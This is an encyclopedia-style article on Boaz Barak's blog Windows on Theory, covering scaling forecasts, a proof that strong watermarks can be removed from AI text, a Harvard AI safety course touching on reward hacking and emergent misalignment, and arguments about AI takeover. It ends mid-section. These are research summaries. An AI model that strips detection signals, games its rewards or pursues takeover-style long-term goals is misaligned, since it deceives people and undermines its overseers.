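# Windows on Theory: Boaz Barak's blog on scaling, AGI and AI safety

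## What is Windows on Theory, and how did it come to write about AI?

Windows on Theory is a blog about theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot do efficiently. Its main author is Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Since 2022 he has used much of the blog for essays on how far artificial intelligence will improve and whether people can keep it safe and under control.

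Researchers at Microsoft's Silicon Valley laboratory started Windows on Theory, and one of them, Omer Reingold, wrote the first post on 14 February 2012, according to the blog's history. The name alluded to their employer. In *New Theory Blog Sets Sail*, Reingold told Knies that he expected at least ten editors within a couple of months and hoped for a "democratic group blog". Microsoft closed the laboratory in September 2014 and the group scattered. Reingold later wrote that he had lost his taste for blogging, which for him had meant discussing posts with colleagues down the hall, and that he and others were opening a new theory blog at Stanford. Barak, whom the founders had invited from Microsoft's New England laboratory, kept Windows on Theory going. In 2026 it publishes his essays, his students' lecture notes and guest posts about theory conferences and prizes.

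### From cryptography to AI

Barak received his doctorate from the Weizmann Institute in Israel in 2004 with a thesis on cryptography, then worked at Princeton, Microsoft Research and Harvard (Barak, 2025, *Curriculum Vitae*). He also wrote a graduate textbook with Sanjeev Arora on computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires. His early posts cover similar subjects. One from July 2012 discusses the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved statement about how hard it is to solve certain problems even approximately. In 2014 he and two co-authors published a protocol in *Nature* for checking that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. In his writing on AI, he returns to the question behind that work, which is what a weak checker can establish about a party it has no reason to trust.

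The papers in Barak's CV turn to neural networks in 2019, and so does the blog. That November, he wrote in *Puzzles of modern machine learning* about a problem with the textbook theory, according to which a model with more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples risks memorising the examples and failing on new ones. Engineers were routinely training networks with millions of parameters on tens of thousands of examples, and the networks worked. Worse for the theory, the same kind of network could fit a training set perfectly even after researchers replaced the labels with random ones. The theorems were still true, but they gave no guarantees about the networks people used.

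He then argued, in a November 2022 essay, that AI would not take over the world by out-planning people. In 2023 he began to write about the shape of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. He also posts many of these essays on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many readers take the danger of AI takeover very seriously and say so in the comments.

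Barak joined OpenAI in January 2024 and works on its alignment team. Alignment means making an AI system do what its developers and users intend. Since autumn 2025 he has worked part time at both institutions, according to his home page. The blog's standing disclaimer is that "his opinions are his own and do not represent either".

Readers still have reason to keep Barak's job in mind. He writes about whether the leading AI companies can make their products safe while one of them employs him, and he presumably knows things about its models that he cannot publish. The forum lists seven posts by him between November 2022 and August 2023, then none until January 2025. He wrote the essay against the takeover scenario fourteen months before he took the job, so his employment cannot explain it, though he did speak at an OpenAI workshop on alignment in February 2023, before he joined. There is more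 reason for caution with the later posts, which he wrote while working there. In January 2026 he co-signed an enthusiastic piece about "confession", a method from OpenAI's alignment blog, and two weeks later he published his thoughts on the constitution that Anthropic, a competitor, wrote for its model Claude.

### Fitting a curve or teaching a student

In June 2022, Barak argued that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is closer to teaching a person a skill than to statistics. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* responds to people who, as often happens, dismiss deep learning as "simply statistics". Barak grants that the code looks like statistics, but supports his view of the underlying process by comparing what each view would lead us to expect.

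Take fitting first. A statistician has data points (x, y) and supposes that each y equals f₀(x) plus noise, where f₀ is the unknown truth. An algorithm then searches for a function f that makes L(f) + R(f) small. L measures how badly f fits the data and R is an optional penalty for complexity. Several expectations follow:

- There is a best size of model. Too small a class of functions cannot express the truth, and too large a class needs more data than the statistician has.
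- Extra material can hurt, for instance when the data have many irrelevant features or come from two different sources.
- Returns diminish. Getting the error down to ε often takes about k/ε² examples for some constant k, so halving the error takes four times the data. If n examples gave 90% accuracy, 95% needs roughly 3n more.
- Details such as the exact penalty or dataset make a large difference to the result.

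A student learning to compute derivatives improves with more exercises, and mixing in some algebra does no harm. At some point the student suddenly understands a concept, and a whole class of problems becomes easy. Students with different textbooks end up knowing much the same thing, and some problems are harder than others for nearly everyone. Students can also use what they learned on tasks that were never in the exercises.

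Barak thinks large networks behave more like the student. His main example is self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from raw data without labels, for example by filling in a missing part of a picture or predicting the next word. The network turns each input into a list of numbers called a representation, and a very simple classifier then learns the labelled task from these representations. The simple classifier is ordinary statistics, so anything remarkable must happen in the first stage. In that stage, more data and greater variety both improve the representation, one representation serves many tasks, and the amount of resources usually predicts performance better than the choice among reasonable training objectives does.

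Barak's evidence varies in strength. For sudden new abilities he points to PaLM, a Google language model that improved in jumps on some benchmarks as it grew, but he notes that the plots cover only three model sizes. Ten months later he added that such graphs put size on a logarithmic axis and would look much less abrupt on a linear one. He also points out that some examples are harder than others, but concedes that statistical models of mixed data can show the same thing, so this doesn't favor either picture. His most persuasive evidence is an experiment he ran with Yamini Bansal and Preetum Nakkiran. They joined the early layers of a network that had learned without labels to the late layers of one that had learned with labels, and used a random network as a control to check the method. The hybrid lost little accuracy. Two quite different training objectives had apparently produced interchangeable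 internal representations, as one would expect from the student picture.

He does not offer a theory. He leaves "skill" undefined, calls the student metaphor "hardly perfect" and suspects that no complete theory of deep learning exists. But the post helps explain his later thinking. If resources matter more than the details of training, a forecaster can predict something about future AI by counting resources. Researchers do this with scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's error falls as its size, data and computation grow.

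### The safety lecture of 2023

In April 2023 Barak wrote up a lecture to his deep learning class as *Thoughts on AI safety*. He lists seven kinds of risk, from self-driving car crashes and unfair bail decisions to AI systems that themselves act as adversaries, and suggests sorting them by whether market incentives and better technology reduce or increase each one. He starts by assuming that AI, like earlier technological revolutions, will be good on balance over the long run, though there is no guarantee that everyone will share in the benefits.

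He describes two pictures of a superhuman AI. The "genie" pursues one objective relentlessly and grants wishes in ways nobody wanted. The "alien" is intelligent in the messy way people are, with no single goal, but could still be dangerous, as humans were to the Neanderthals. The genie worry comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. The system might learn to pursue the reward instead of what the reward was meant to measure.

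Barak answers by comparing the data used in two stages of training. Anthropic had trained a chatbot on about 10¹¹ tokens (pieces of words) of ordinary text, but used only about 10⁵ human judgements for the reinforcement learning, a million times fewer. If intelligence comes from data and computation, then training on text creates it and reinforcement learning only shapes it. He argues that the model produced by the first stage imitates everyone who wrote the text, and is better thought of as an engine on which many agents can run, some well-meaning and some not, than as an individual with aims.

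The ratio is now dated, because a count of human judgements does not measure the reinforcement learning used to teach models such as DeepSeek-R1 to reason. Barak's students were reading the paper on that Chinese model by autumn 2025. The engine argument holds up better, but it depends on defenders having the same engine as attackers.

The lecture's other theme is that checking is easier than creating. Complexity theorists know this as the P versus NP conjecture, which is roughly that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not to find. Barak borrows a practical version from the machine learning researcher Zico Kolter. Suppose a task takes you time G to do yourself, an AI's answer takes time V to check, and the answer is right with probability p. If you always check, and do the work yourself when the check fails, your expected time is V + (1 − p)G. This is less than G whenever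 V is less than pG. If a task takes you an hour and the AI is right half the time, using it saves you time on average if you can check its answer in under thirty minutes.

This assumes the check is reliable, and Barak admitted that for AI it often isn't. In cryptography, a verifier can push the chance of error towards zero by putting in more effort. Nobody had a method like that for checking the output of language models in general, though he saw promise in having models write formal proofs for a computer to check.

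### A theorem about watermarks

Seven months later, the same principle appeared on the attacker's side. A watermark here is a hidden statistical signal that a company builds into its model's output to identify it later as machine-made. Many people hoped that watermarks would help against cheating and disinformation. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, a post for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) complained that precise definitions of resistance to tampering were hard to find, and supplied some. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) give the proofs in the accompanying paper, *Watermarks in the Sand*.

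A watermarking scheme uses one algorithm to plant a signal and another to detect it. The scheme is *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can remove the watermark without making the output significantly worse. The attacker can query the model but cannot look inside it, and has no other model that is as good. A *weak* scheme only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to at most a certain fraction of the words.

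The definition turns on quality, and this is the clever part. A student who wants to pass off an essay doesn't need the same essay without the watermark. Any essay that would get the same grade will do. So the authors introduce a function Q(x, y) between 0 and 1 that grades y as a response to the prompt x, and make two assumptions:

1. The attacker can compute Q, that is, can tell good answers from bad ones, at least up to the quality that the model produces.
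2. The prompt has many good answers, and the attacker has a way of varying an answer that keeps its quality often enough and can reach a wide range of those good answers.

Under these assumptions, strong watermarking is provably impossible. For every scheme, even one whose detector depends on a secret key, an efficient attacker can turn a watermarked answer y into an answer y′ with Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y) that, with high probability, has no watermark.

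Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of its two assumptions. The second is hard to reject entirely, because a prompt with only one correct answer leaves no room for a watermark, and a detector that rarely flags human writing must leave most good answers unmarked. The first seems easier to challenge, since many people can't judge an essay in a field they don't know. Zhang and colleagues reply that judging is easier than writing, and that the attacker can use the watermarked model itself to grade the text. They expect both assumptions to become safer as models improve, which would favour the attacker. In tests on three published schemes for watermarking text, their attack brought the average detection score below the usual threshold each time. A separate model compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 to +1, and the average loss of quality was under 0.1.

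Weak watermarks are still possible. They can help a developer keep AI-generated text out of the next model's training data, catch someone who copies and pastes, and make lazy cheating a bit harder. But the result removes the hope that watermarks could stop a determined adversary, and the researchers asked regulators to plan on that basis. They call their own implementation inefficient, and it covered text, while the watermarks in wide use at the time were on images.

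### The Harvard course

Barak announced a full course on the subject, CS 2881R, in July 2025 in his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*. Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, wrote in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in the interest form and about 70 took the class. Applicants had to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated tasks. Each week had readings and a lecture of nearly three hours, and most weeks students gave a short talk on an experiment. Groups of students also wrote up the classes for LessWrong, beginning with Chooi, Siwek and Wang on the first lecture.

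Harvard's *CS 2881R* syllabus (2025) set a small reinforcement learning experiment for the second week. The experiment gives each of 10,000 notable people's names a score Pᵢ. The program opens its prompt with "You are X", picking the name with probability proportional to exp(Pᵢ). With equal scores, every name has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and adding about 0.7 to one score doubles that name's odds. The program then puts benchmark questions to a language model and adjusts the scores to favour names that lead to better answers. Only the scores change, not the language model. In the final projects, four students studied "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up a trait of another, such as a liking for owls, from unrelated data such as lists of numbers.

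In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, written a few weeks into the term, Barak (2025) was pleased with the experiments, including the ones that failed, because researchers rarely hear about dead ends. He was less happy with his time management and worried that the lectures were too philosophical to give students enough practice. When students wrote their own specifications for how a model should behave, he found the discussion good enough that it might affect his thinking about OpenAI's specification.

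He also raised his own conflict of interest. He wrote that it was easier for him to get speakers from OpenAI, and he listed seven confirmed guests from elsewhere, including researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the evaluation group METR. The syllabus shows this mix in only some weeks. The weeks on interpretability and on scheming had guests from several organisations or only from outside OpenAI, but the only guest on content policy and the only guest on the economy both came from OpenAI. The course spent a week on AI systems that improve themselves, a danger that one reader of Rinberg's account worried such a course would brush aside. The 21 students who answered a survey expressed a fairly strong wish for more time to question the guests and challenge contested claims. Students still rated the course well, giving it 4.43 out of 5 overall in Harvard's official evaluation (2025),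 against a department average of 3.99.

The autumn 2026 edition, whose lecture notes appear on Windows on Theory, has a different mix of speakers. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who had also taught in 2025, spoke on AI's hacking abilities. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee known for his warnings about fast AI progress, taught the class on self-improvement. The academic economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones gave the economics lecture, which OpenAI's chief economist had given the year before. On 8 October John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, lectured on grading and reward hacking, where a model learns to get a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

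## How does the blog measure AI progress and predict where scaling leads?

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (June 2022), published five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Barak tried to estimate how large a language model would have to be to do a person's job, and what it would cost. He wanted to move the debate about AGI from philosophy to questions with numerical answers, but warned that the answers would be very rough.

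### The price of a ten-trillion-parameter model

He defined AGI in economic terms, as a system that can work as an above-average employee in many remote jobs. He dismissed high IQ test scores as a parlour trick and set aside superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across most intellectual tasks, as too speculative to calculate. For the sake of argument, he assumed that a larger version of existing language models would be enough to reach AGI.

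The largest model Barak considered, Google's PaLM, had about half a trillion parameters. On BIG-bench, a collection of test tasks, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of a model's size, and on many tasks the best models still scored under 20 out of 100. One loose estimate put the human brain at 100 trillion parameters. Barak settled on 10 to 100 trillion, and called even that range extremely rough.

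The training cost is easy to recalculate. GPT-3, with roughly 0.1 trillion parameters, cost something like $5 million to train. A model with X trillion parameters is 10X times as large, so each step of training costs 10X times as much. It also needs about 10X times as much text, because researchers at DeepMind had found that model and data should grow together. The cost therefore grows with the square of the size:

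$5 million × (10X)² = $0.5 billion × X²

The cost is $50 billion for X = 10 and $5 trillion for X = 100. Barak thought a system costing more than $100 billion to train might never get built.

Barak also estimated the cost of running the model. A person speaks about 10,000 tokens an hour. He multiplied this by 10 to 100 because workers think more than they say and a reliable system might have to draft many answers and pick the best. He optimistically assumed that a dollar would buy 10,000/X tokens from a model with X trillion parameters, so a ten-trillion-parameter worker would cost between $100 and $1,000 an hour.

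The $50 billion was probably too high even in 2022. Barak also wrote that a dollar rented an Nvidia A100 chip for an hour, enough for about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A year later he estimated that training GPT-3.5, the successor to GPT-3, took about 10²³ FLOP. Ten thousand times that is 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost $1 billion at the rental price. This figure is too low because it leaves out failed runs and the cost of connecting thousands of chips, but it is only a fiftieth of the $50 billion.

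By 2026, 10²⁷ FLOP was no longer an outlandish amount of computation. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 10²⁵. Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* discusses whether fivefold yearly growth in computation will continue. Three years of such growth from GPT-4 gives 1.25 × 10²⁷, about what Barak's smaller model would need. This figure extrapolates the trend and does not measure any particular model, and the leading companies do not publish their parameter counts.

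A budget of that size also doesn't have to go toward ten trillion parameters. One reader pointed out in a comment on the post that a developer can use a smaller model and give it more computation when it answers, by letting it reason in steps or try many solutions. Barak replied that this might work for restricted domains such as coding, but that open-ended tasks would still need the large model. The rise of reasoning models has supported the reader's view, though Barak had himself suggested using small "verifier" models to choose among a large model's answers. He concluded that useful general AI was probably achievable but would take more than scale.

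### Straight lines and uneven skills

Another way to estimate the computation needed for AGI is to look at biology. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" compared AI training with the computation done by a human brain over a lifetime, and by evolution over its whole history. Her estimates included 10²⁴ FLOP for the lifetime and 10⁴¹ for evolution. The lifetime figure assumes that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*, a talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, instead uses a figure of one operation per synapse per millisecond. With 100 trillion synapses, that is 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 10²⁶ over the same lifetime. GPT-4's training used ten times as much computation as a human lifetime by Cotra's estimate, but a tenth as much by the talk's.

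Barak responded in July 2023 with *The shape of AGI*, in which he considered what AGI systems would look like but declined to predict when they would arrive. He argued that capability would grow linearly with time, because it has grown roughly with the logarithm of computation, and the computation a fixed sum can buy grows exponentially. If capability is a + b·log₁₀(F), where F is the computation, and F grows tenfold every T years, then capability rises by b/T each year. Doubling the computation adds only about 0.3b. As he had put it in 2022, if we build a virtual sixth-grader, we should expect a virtual seventh-grader the following year, not an Einstein. He thought AI that improves AI would make capability grow faster, but still linearly.

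Barak uses GPT-4 as an example of gradual progress. It used about a hundred times the computation of GPT-3.5, and he judged the improvement to be like the difference between a high-school student and a college student rather than between a chimpanzee and a human. He grants that single abilities can appear rather suddenly. But a job needs many abilities, and their average improves gradually even when each one appears suddenly.

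A commenter gave a good counterexample. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's group estimated that, without better algorithms, language models would need 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on MATH, a set of competition problems. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 73% by working in steps, running code and checking its own answers. Barak replied that such inventions make the line steeper, and that AI needs a supply of them to stay on an exponential path at all. That is a fair defence of the line's shape, but it makes the argument much less useful as a forecast. Nobody has defined the unit on the capability axis, and if new methods can change the slope this much, almost any history will fit a straight line.

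Barak also claimed that AI and people would remain "incomparable" for a long time, each better at some things. GPT-4 scored above the median on a range of advanced school exams, yet it lost at tic-tac-toe and failed to detect the loss. He therefore expected firms to reorganise work around AI's odd skills instead of replacing employees one by one. He cited a study that found automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator.

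*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) estimates that this mixed period will last about 7X years if the hardest human skill takes X orders of magnitude more computation than the easiest. The 7 comes from Moore's law: if computation doubles every two years, tenfold growth takes 2 × log₂10, or about 6.6, years. A gap of three orders of magnitude would therefore take about 21 years to close. Barak was right that AI skills would be uneven, but his estimate of how long they would stay uneven leaves out the large rise in companies' spending. If computation grows fivefold a year, tenfold growth takes only 1.4 years, and the same gap closes in a little over four.

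### Why smooth progress can look like a jump

Researchers call an ability "emergent" if small models do no better than chance at a task and larger ones suddenly do well, at a size nobody could predict. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jump often comes from how researchers score the task. For example, when models add two four-digit numbers, their scores jump at some size if researchers count only perfect answers, but the same models improve steadily if researchers count the wrong digits.

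In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), Barak compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Her jumps get a little higher every week, but her chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain within a short time. He denies that this makes emergence an illusion, because in real life we often do care about the hurdle. A long piece of reasoning fails if one step fails. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ:

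| Reliability of each step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Raising a model's success rate per step, p, from 90% to 99% looks like a modest gain on a test of single steps, but on a twenty-step task it turns a system that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. A model has an even chance of completing a task of about 0.69/(1 − p) steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can manage.

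METR, the evaluation group, measures something similar, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), Barak reports METR's estimate that this length doubles about every seven months, perhaps faster since 2024, and uses six months for simplicity. Halving the error per step every six months would produce this six-month doubling. So would other changes, such as models learning to notice and repair their mistakes, a possibility that the formula pⁿ excludes.

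The formula also cannot explain every jump. In GPT-3's published results, which Barak discusses in the metaphors post, a model with 13 billion parameters got 9.2% of three-digit subtractions right and one with 175 billion got 94.2%. Yet the larger model was only slightly better at its training task, giving the correct next token a probability of roughly 17.7% instead of 14%. If each subtraction requires getting three digits right independently, accuracy per digit must have risen from about 45% to 98%, which is also a large jump. Multiplying the accuracies together makes the rise steeper, but something else must have improved the accuracy per digit.

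Grokking is a similar puzzle that occurs during the training of a single network. Power and colleagues trained a network on modular division, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. It soon got every training example right, but it did no better than chance on new examples until much later, when it rapidly became perfect. Each answer is a single result, so a chain of steps can't explain the delayed jump. Barak, Edelman and others found a clue in a related problem, in which a network must learn whether a hidden subset of its inputs contains an odd number of ones. Both the error and the training loss, a smoother measure, fell abruptly, but the network's weights on the relevant inputs had been growing all along. A more lenient score would not have revealed that progress, so the researchers had to look inside the network.

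This is discouraging for forecasters because we can often break a task into predictable steps only after we know how to solve it. Barak concludes that even someone who could predict a model's average error exactly might not know which new tasks it would solve with ten times the computation. Jason Wei, who helped make emergent abilities a research topic, also stresses in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that these abilities are hard to predict from the results of smaller models.

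### Intelligence as something you can rent

Barak nevertheless thought computation was the best available measure of a model's general ability. In *The local unit of intelligence is FLOPs* (2023), he compares computation to money, which measures wealth imperfectly but well enough within one place and time. Computation is useful for ranking well-trained models of the same general design, but not for comparing a model with a person or an elephant. This restriction matters because, as one commenter objected, adding computation to a lookup table doesn't make it intelligent.

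He used this measure to quantify the argument from his safety lecture that a model trained on text can power many agents. In 2023, developers used over 99.9% of a chatbot's training computation on predicting text and the rest on making it follow instructions. *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) compares the text predictor to a forklift, which lets a weak person lift more than a champion weightlifter but leaves the driver to decide where to go. Because many agents can use the same predictor, Barak thought a world of many competing agents was more likely than one with a single dominant agent, though not necessarily safer.

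The best objection on LessWrong came from a commenter who accepted that intelligence and agency (the ability to form and carry out plans) are different, but argued that in practice, training a network to accomplish many difficult tasks produces both. The commenter added that a text predictor is easy to turn into an agent, and that competition gives companies a reason to do it. Barak replied that he didn't doubt people would build agents, or that they would be useful. But he argued that most of the learning behind their intelligence had to come from fixed data, because nobody could carry out trillions of training steps by having a model act in the world and wait for a reward.

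The reply addresses only part of the objection. Even if 99.9% of the computation goes into prediction, the last 0.1% can determine what the system tries to do, and a little training in planning may greatly change what it achieves. Both this figure and the ratio in his lecture predate reasoning models. Barak had considered getting around the limits of fixed data by having a model write scientific papers, review them and learn from the best. He thought such a model could still be a forklift, but admitted that this was uncertain because the model's output would feed back into its training.

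A month later, Barak criticized several metaphors for AI. He objects to "stochastic parrot", Emily Bender and her co-authors' name for language models, because slightly better imitation of text turned out to bring much better calculation. He thinks Ted Chiang's "blurry JPEG of the web" captures the compression but doesn't explain why 100 million people wanted to use the result. Calling AI a new species suggests that every strong AI will be an individual with aims, whereas Barak expects only that some will be. He acknowledges that his forklift comparison is also a metaphor, and defends such comparisons as aids to intuition. He recommends saying that one aspect of AI is like X, and being suspicious of anyone who says that AI is like X and will therefore certainly cause Y.

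### Five worlds

Barak also listed possible futures, without giving them probabilities, in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), which he wrote with Scott Aaronson, a fellow complexity theorist who writes the blog *Shtetl-Optimized*. They borrowed the format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds, from Algorithmica to Cryptomania, that correspond to different answers to the P versus NP problem and to the main open questions of cryptography.

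Aaronson and Barak ask whether AI will keep improving, and if so, whether civilisation will continue in a form we would recognise. They then divide each kind of future by whether it goes well for people:

- In AI-Fizzle, progress runs out of steam or reliable AI stays too expensive for most jobs.
- In Futurama, AI matches the industrial revolution in importance, remains a tool and does much more good than harm.
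- In AI-Dystopia, the technology is about the same, but it brings mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny, wealthy elite.
- In Singularia, AI improves itself without human help and treats us as a benevolent god would.
- In Paperclipalypse, AI of similar power kills us, out of hostility or indifference.

The analogy to Impagliazzo's worlds is slightly misleading. His worlds depend on mathematical conjectures, so we already live in one of them and just don't know which. The AI worlds are possible outcomes, and "Five Worlds of AI" acknowledges that they can blend or follow one another. One person could also call a future Futurama while another calls it AI-Dystopia. The list is more useful for showing why people disagree about regulation. Someone who expects Futurama will want antitrust law and perhaps trials like those for new drugs, while someone who expects Paperclipalypse will think that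 only a worldwide halt could help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of such a halt, objected in the comments to the description of an AI with one strange, overriding goal. He wrote that an AI could have thousands of desires, and if even a tenth of them had no natural limit, satisfying them could use up the nearby galaxies and leave no room for us. Barak answered that a thousand unlimited goals are much the same as one. He expects an intelligent system to conserve species and resources because it can't predict what it will need later. This may give an AI a reason to keep some people around, but it doesn't give it a reason to leave them in charge.

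The forecasting site Metaculus turned the list into a question in January 2024, to be settled in 2050. In one undated snapshot of Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), 230 forecasters gave Futurama 27.1%, AI-Dystopia 24.7%, Singularia 20%, Paperclipalypse 16.5% and AI-Fizzle 11.8%. When the question had 245 forecasters, Futurama had risen to 30.6%, and AI-Dystopia and Singularia had barely changed. These numbers are little more than a record of opinion, because no one would survive Paperclipalypse to be rewarded for predicting it, and deciding between Futurama and AI-Dystopia will require a political judgment.

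The events of 2026 count most heavily against AI-Fizzle. In October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Podcast about the Topic* that AI was solving "more and more major open math problems". He mentioned OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic puzzles that Impagliazzo had helped to formulate. These results show that AI progress did not stall in 2023. The version of AI-Fizzle in which AI costs too much to use widely is harder to rule out, because a proof does not show that AI is cheap and reliable enough for ordinary work.

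The most abrupt form of Paperclipalypse, in which AI improves itself so fast that people might not notice, also looks somewhat less likely after years of rapid but visible progress. Paperclipalypse could still happen more slowly. The mathematics doesn't help to tell which is more likely of Futurama and AI-Dystopia, which start from the same technology.

### AGI by 2029, and mathematics after it

Barak gave no date for AGI until January 2025, a year after joining OpenAI. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he predicted that AI would reach "AGI level" in its technical capabilities within two to four years, or between January 2027 and January 2029. He expected AI to surpass people in more and more ways over a similar period, but thought the economic and social effects would take significantly longer. For this forecast, he assumed that future systems would largely be scaled-up versions of the ones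 he knew.

The prediction will be hard to check, because in the same essay he says there will be no distinct "AGI moment" and we may recognise AGI only in retrospect, as economists do with recessions. The most natural test is his own 2023 definition, a system that does most of the tasks in most remote jobs better than the median worker. In an undated snapshot, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first general one. The earlier date falls within Barak's window, but in 2022 he said that Metaculus's definition more or less amounted to passing tests, which he considered a parlour trick. The later date is almost two years after the window ends.

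As of December 2026, the period covered by the forecast has not yet begun. Progress has been fast enough to keep the forecast on track, and early in the year Barak wrote on Windows on Theory that capabilities were still improving exponentially. He had stopped asking whether AI would be able to do research in mathematics, his own field.

In August 2026 Barak published *Math after AI*, a more personal essay. He calls it "undeniable" that AI can contribute to solving mathematical problems, and writes that he shares his colleagues' excitement and grief. Solving an open problem has long been the easiest way to prove that a result is new and interesting, which also makes it a convenient test for AI. But Barak doesn't think solving open problems should be the only use of AI in mathematics, or even the main one. He writes that anyone who hopes AI will never pose good questions, build theories or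 explain results clearly is "bound to be disappointed".

Barak rejects a proposal by a mathematician named Weinreich that departments should reserve jobs for people who avoid AI and give more credit to papers written without it. He argues that if mathematics matters partly for its applications, mathematicians can't ignore discoveries just because a machine helped make them. He still wants people to stay involved, because he thinks education will matter even more if humans are to keep control of their future, and because curiosity often leads to useful discoveries by accident. In 1940 G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, but number theory now underlies public-key cryptography and GPS relies on relativity.

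Barak is also confident that people will be able to understand what AI discovers. He argues that humans have always used abstraction to cope with complexity, and can now teach undergraduates physics that took brilliant people centuries to develop. The precedent is encouraging, but the people who developed those abstractions had to understand them to keep working, whereas an AI system can build on a proof that no person has followed. Barak accepts that mathematicians may not check every step, much as nobody checks a computer's multiplication by hand. That works for multiplication because people understand what the computer is doing, but for a new theory someone would first have to write the explanation.

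In October 2026, thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days to plan for this. According to the organisers' report, *Proofs and Prompts* (2026), one working group dealt with how to evaluate, produce and share research, and another with formalisation, which means writing mathematics in a form a computer can check.

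## Why does Barak think an AI is unlikely to out-plan humanity and take over?

Barak expects AI to outdo people at programming, mathematics and much else, but he doubts that it will end up running the world. He made his main argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, which he published with Ben Edelman in November 2022, about a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The full title specifies a takeover by "3-dimensional chess", meaning strategy so deep that people can't follow it. Edelman was apparently less convinced than Barak, since they told readers on LessWrong that the piece matched Barak's views better than Edelman's.

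The essay is about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. The authors treat deliberate misuse of AI as a real but separate danger. They accept, for the sake of argument, that a single AI system will one day far outperform today's people in many fields.

### People with tools against machines with plans

Barak and Edelman argue that humans facing an AI takeover would have AI systems of their own to write code, find security holes and design proteins. The contest that matters is therefore between AIs with long-term goals and people helped by AIs with short-term goals. Accounts of a takeover often leave out this help and resemble a chess match between humans and a machine, which the machine wins because it is smarter.

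In the essay, an agent has goal X if, in hindsight, the simplest explanation of its actions is that it was trying to achieve X. A goal is long-term if pursuing it takes planning on the scale needed to take over the world, over long periods and among many other agents. Maximising a company's market value over the next decade is a long-term goal. Winning at chess, designing a bridge and picking shares for next week are not, because someone can judge the result on its own merits. An AI with short-term goals can still act in the world, for instance by driving a car.

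Loss of control then requires two hypotheses to be true:

1. There will be a powerful AI with long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

The authors are willing to grant the first. They think a takeover also needs the second, because a hostile AI would have to defeat future humans equipped with short-term AIs.

The second hypothesis may be stronger than necessary. One reader suggested that long-term AIs might be only a little more useful, as if they had 50% more computation, and that this could be enough for almost everyone to adopt them. Short-term AIs would then be nearly as powerful, but few people would use them.

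The authors imagine two ways of running a company to show where they expect AI to be useful. An "AI adviser" simulates the effects of a decision and explains them in measurable terms, such as the market share gained by selling a product at a loss. A human then decides. An "AI CEO" picks an entire strategy that has no short justification and pays off only if the company follows it to the end, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only to someone who can search an enormous number of moves and replies. The authors see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, and doubt that a corporate board would follow one blindly. They can't rule out an AI with superhuman intuition, but find no sign of it in what deep learning had achieved.

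A company could also get from one arrangement to the other gradually. If the adviser is usually right, the human who approves its suggestions has less and less to do. A footnote in the essay describes what happened in chess: in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a program could beat programs alone, but no major tournament of that kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go program, presumably because the human had become superfluous. The authors' answer has to be that business and politics differ from chess, and they make six claims to support it:

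1. As the horizon grows (the time or number of steps between an action and the result by which someone judges it), extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.
2. It may be possible to extract powerful short-term modules from a long-term system.
3. Scaling laws may limit what an AI can achieve with a given amount of data and computation, however cleverly it rewrites its own code.
4. In reinforcement learning, the training signal may shrink exponentially as the horizon grows.
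5. There will be powerful AI systems whose developers trained them on short-term objectives.
6. Short-term training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal is correlated with, or causally related to, the training objective.

### Weather forecasts and Swedish chief executives

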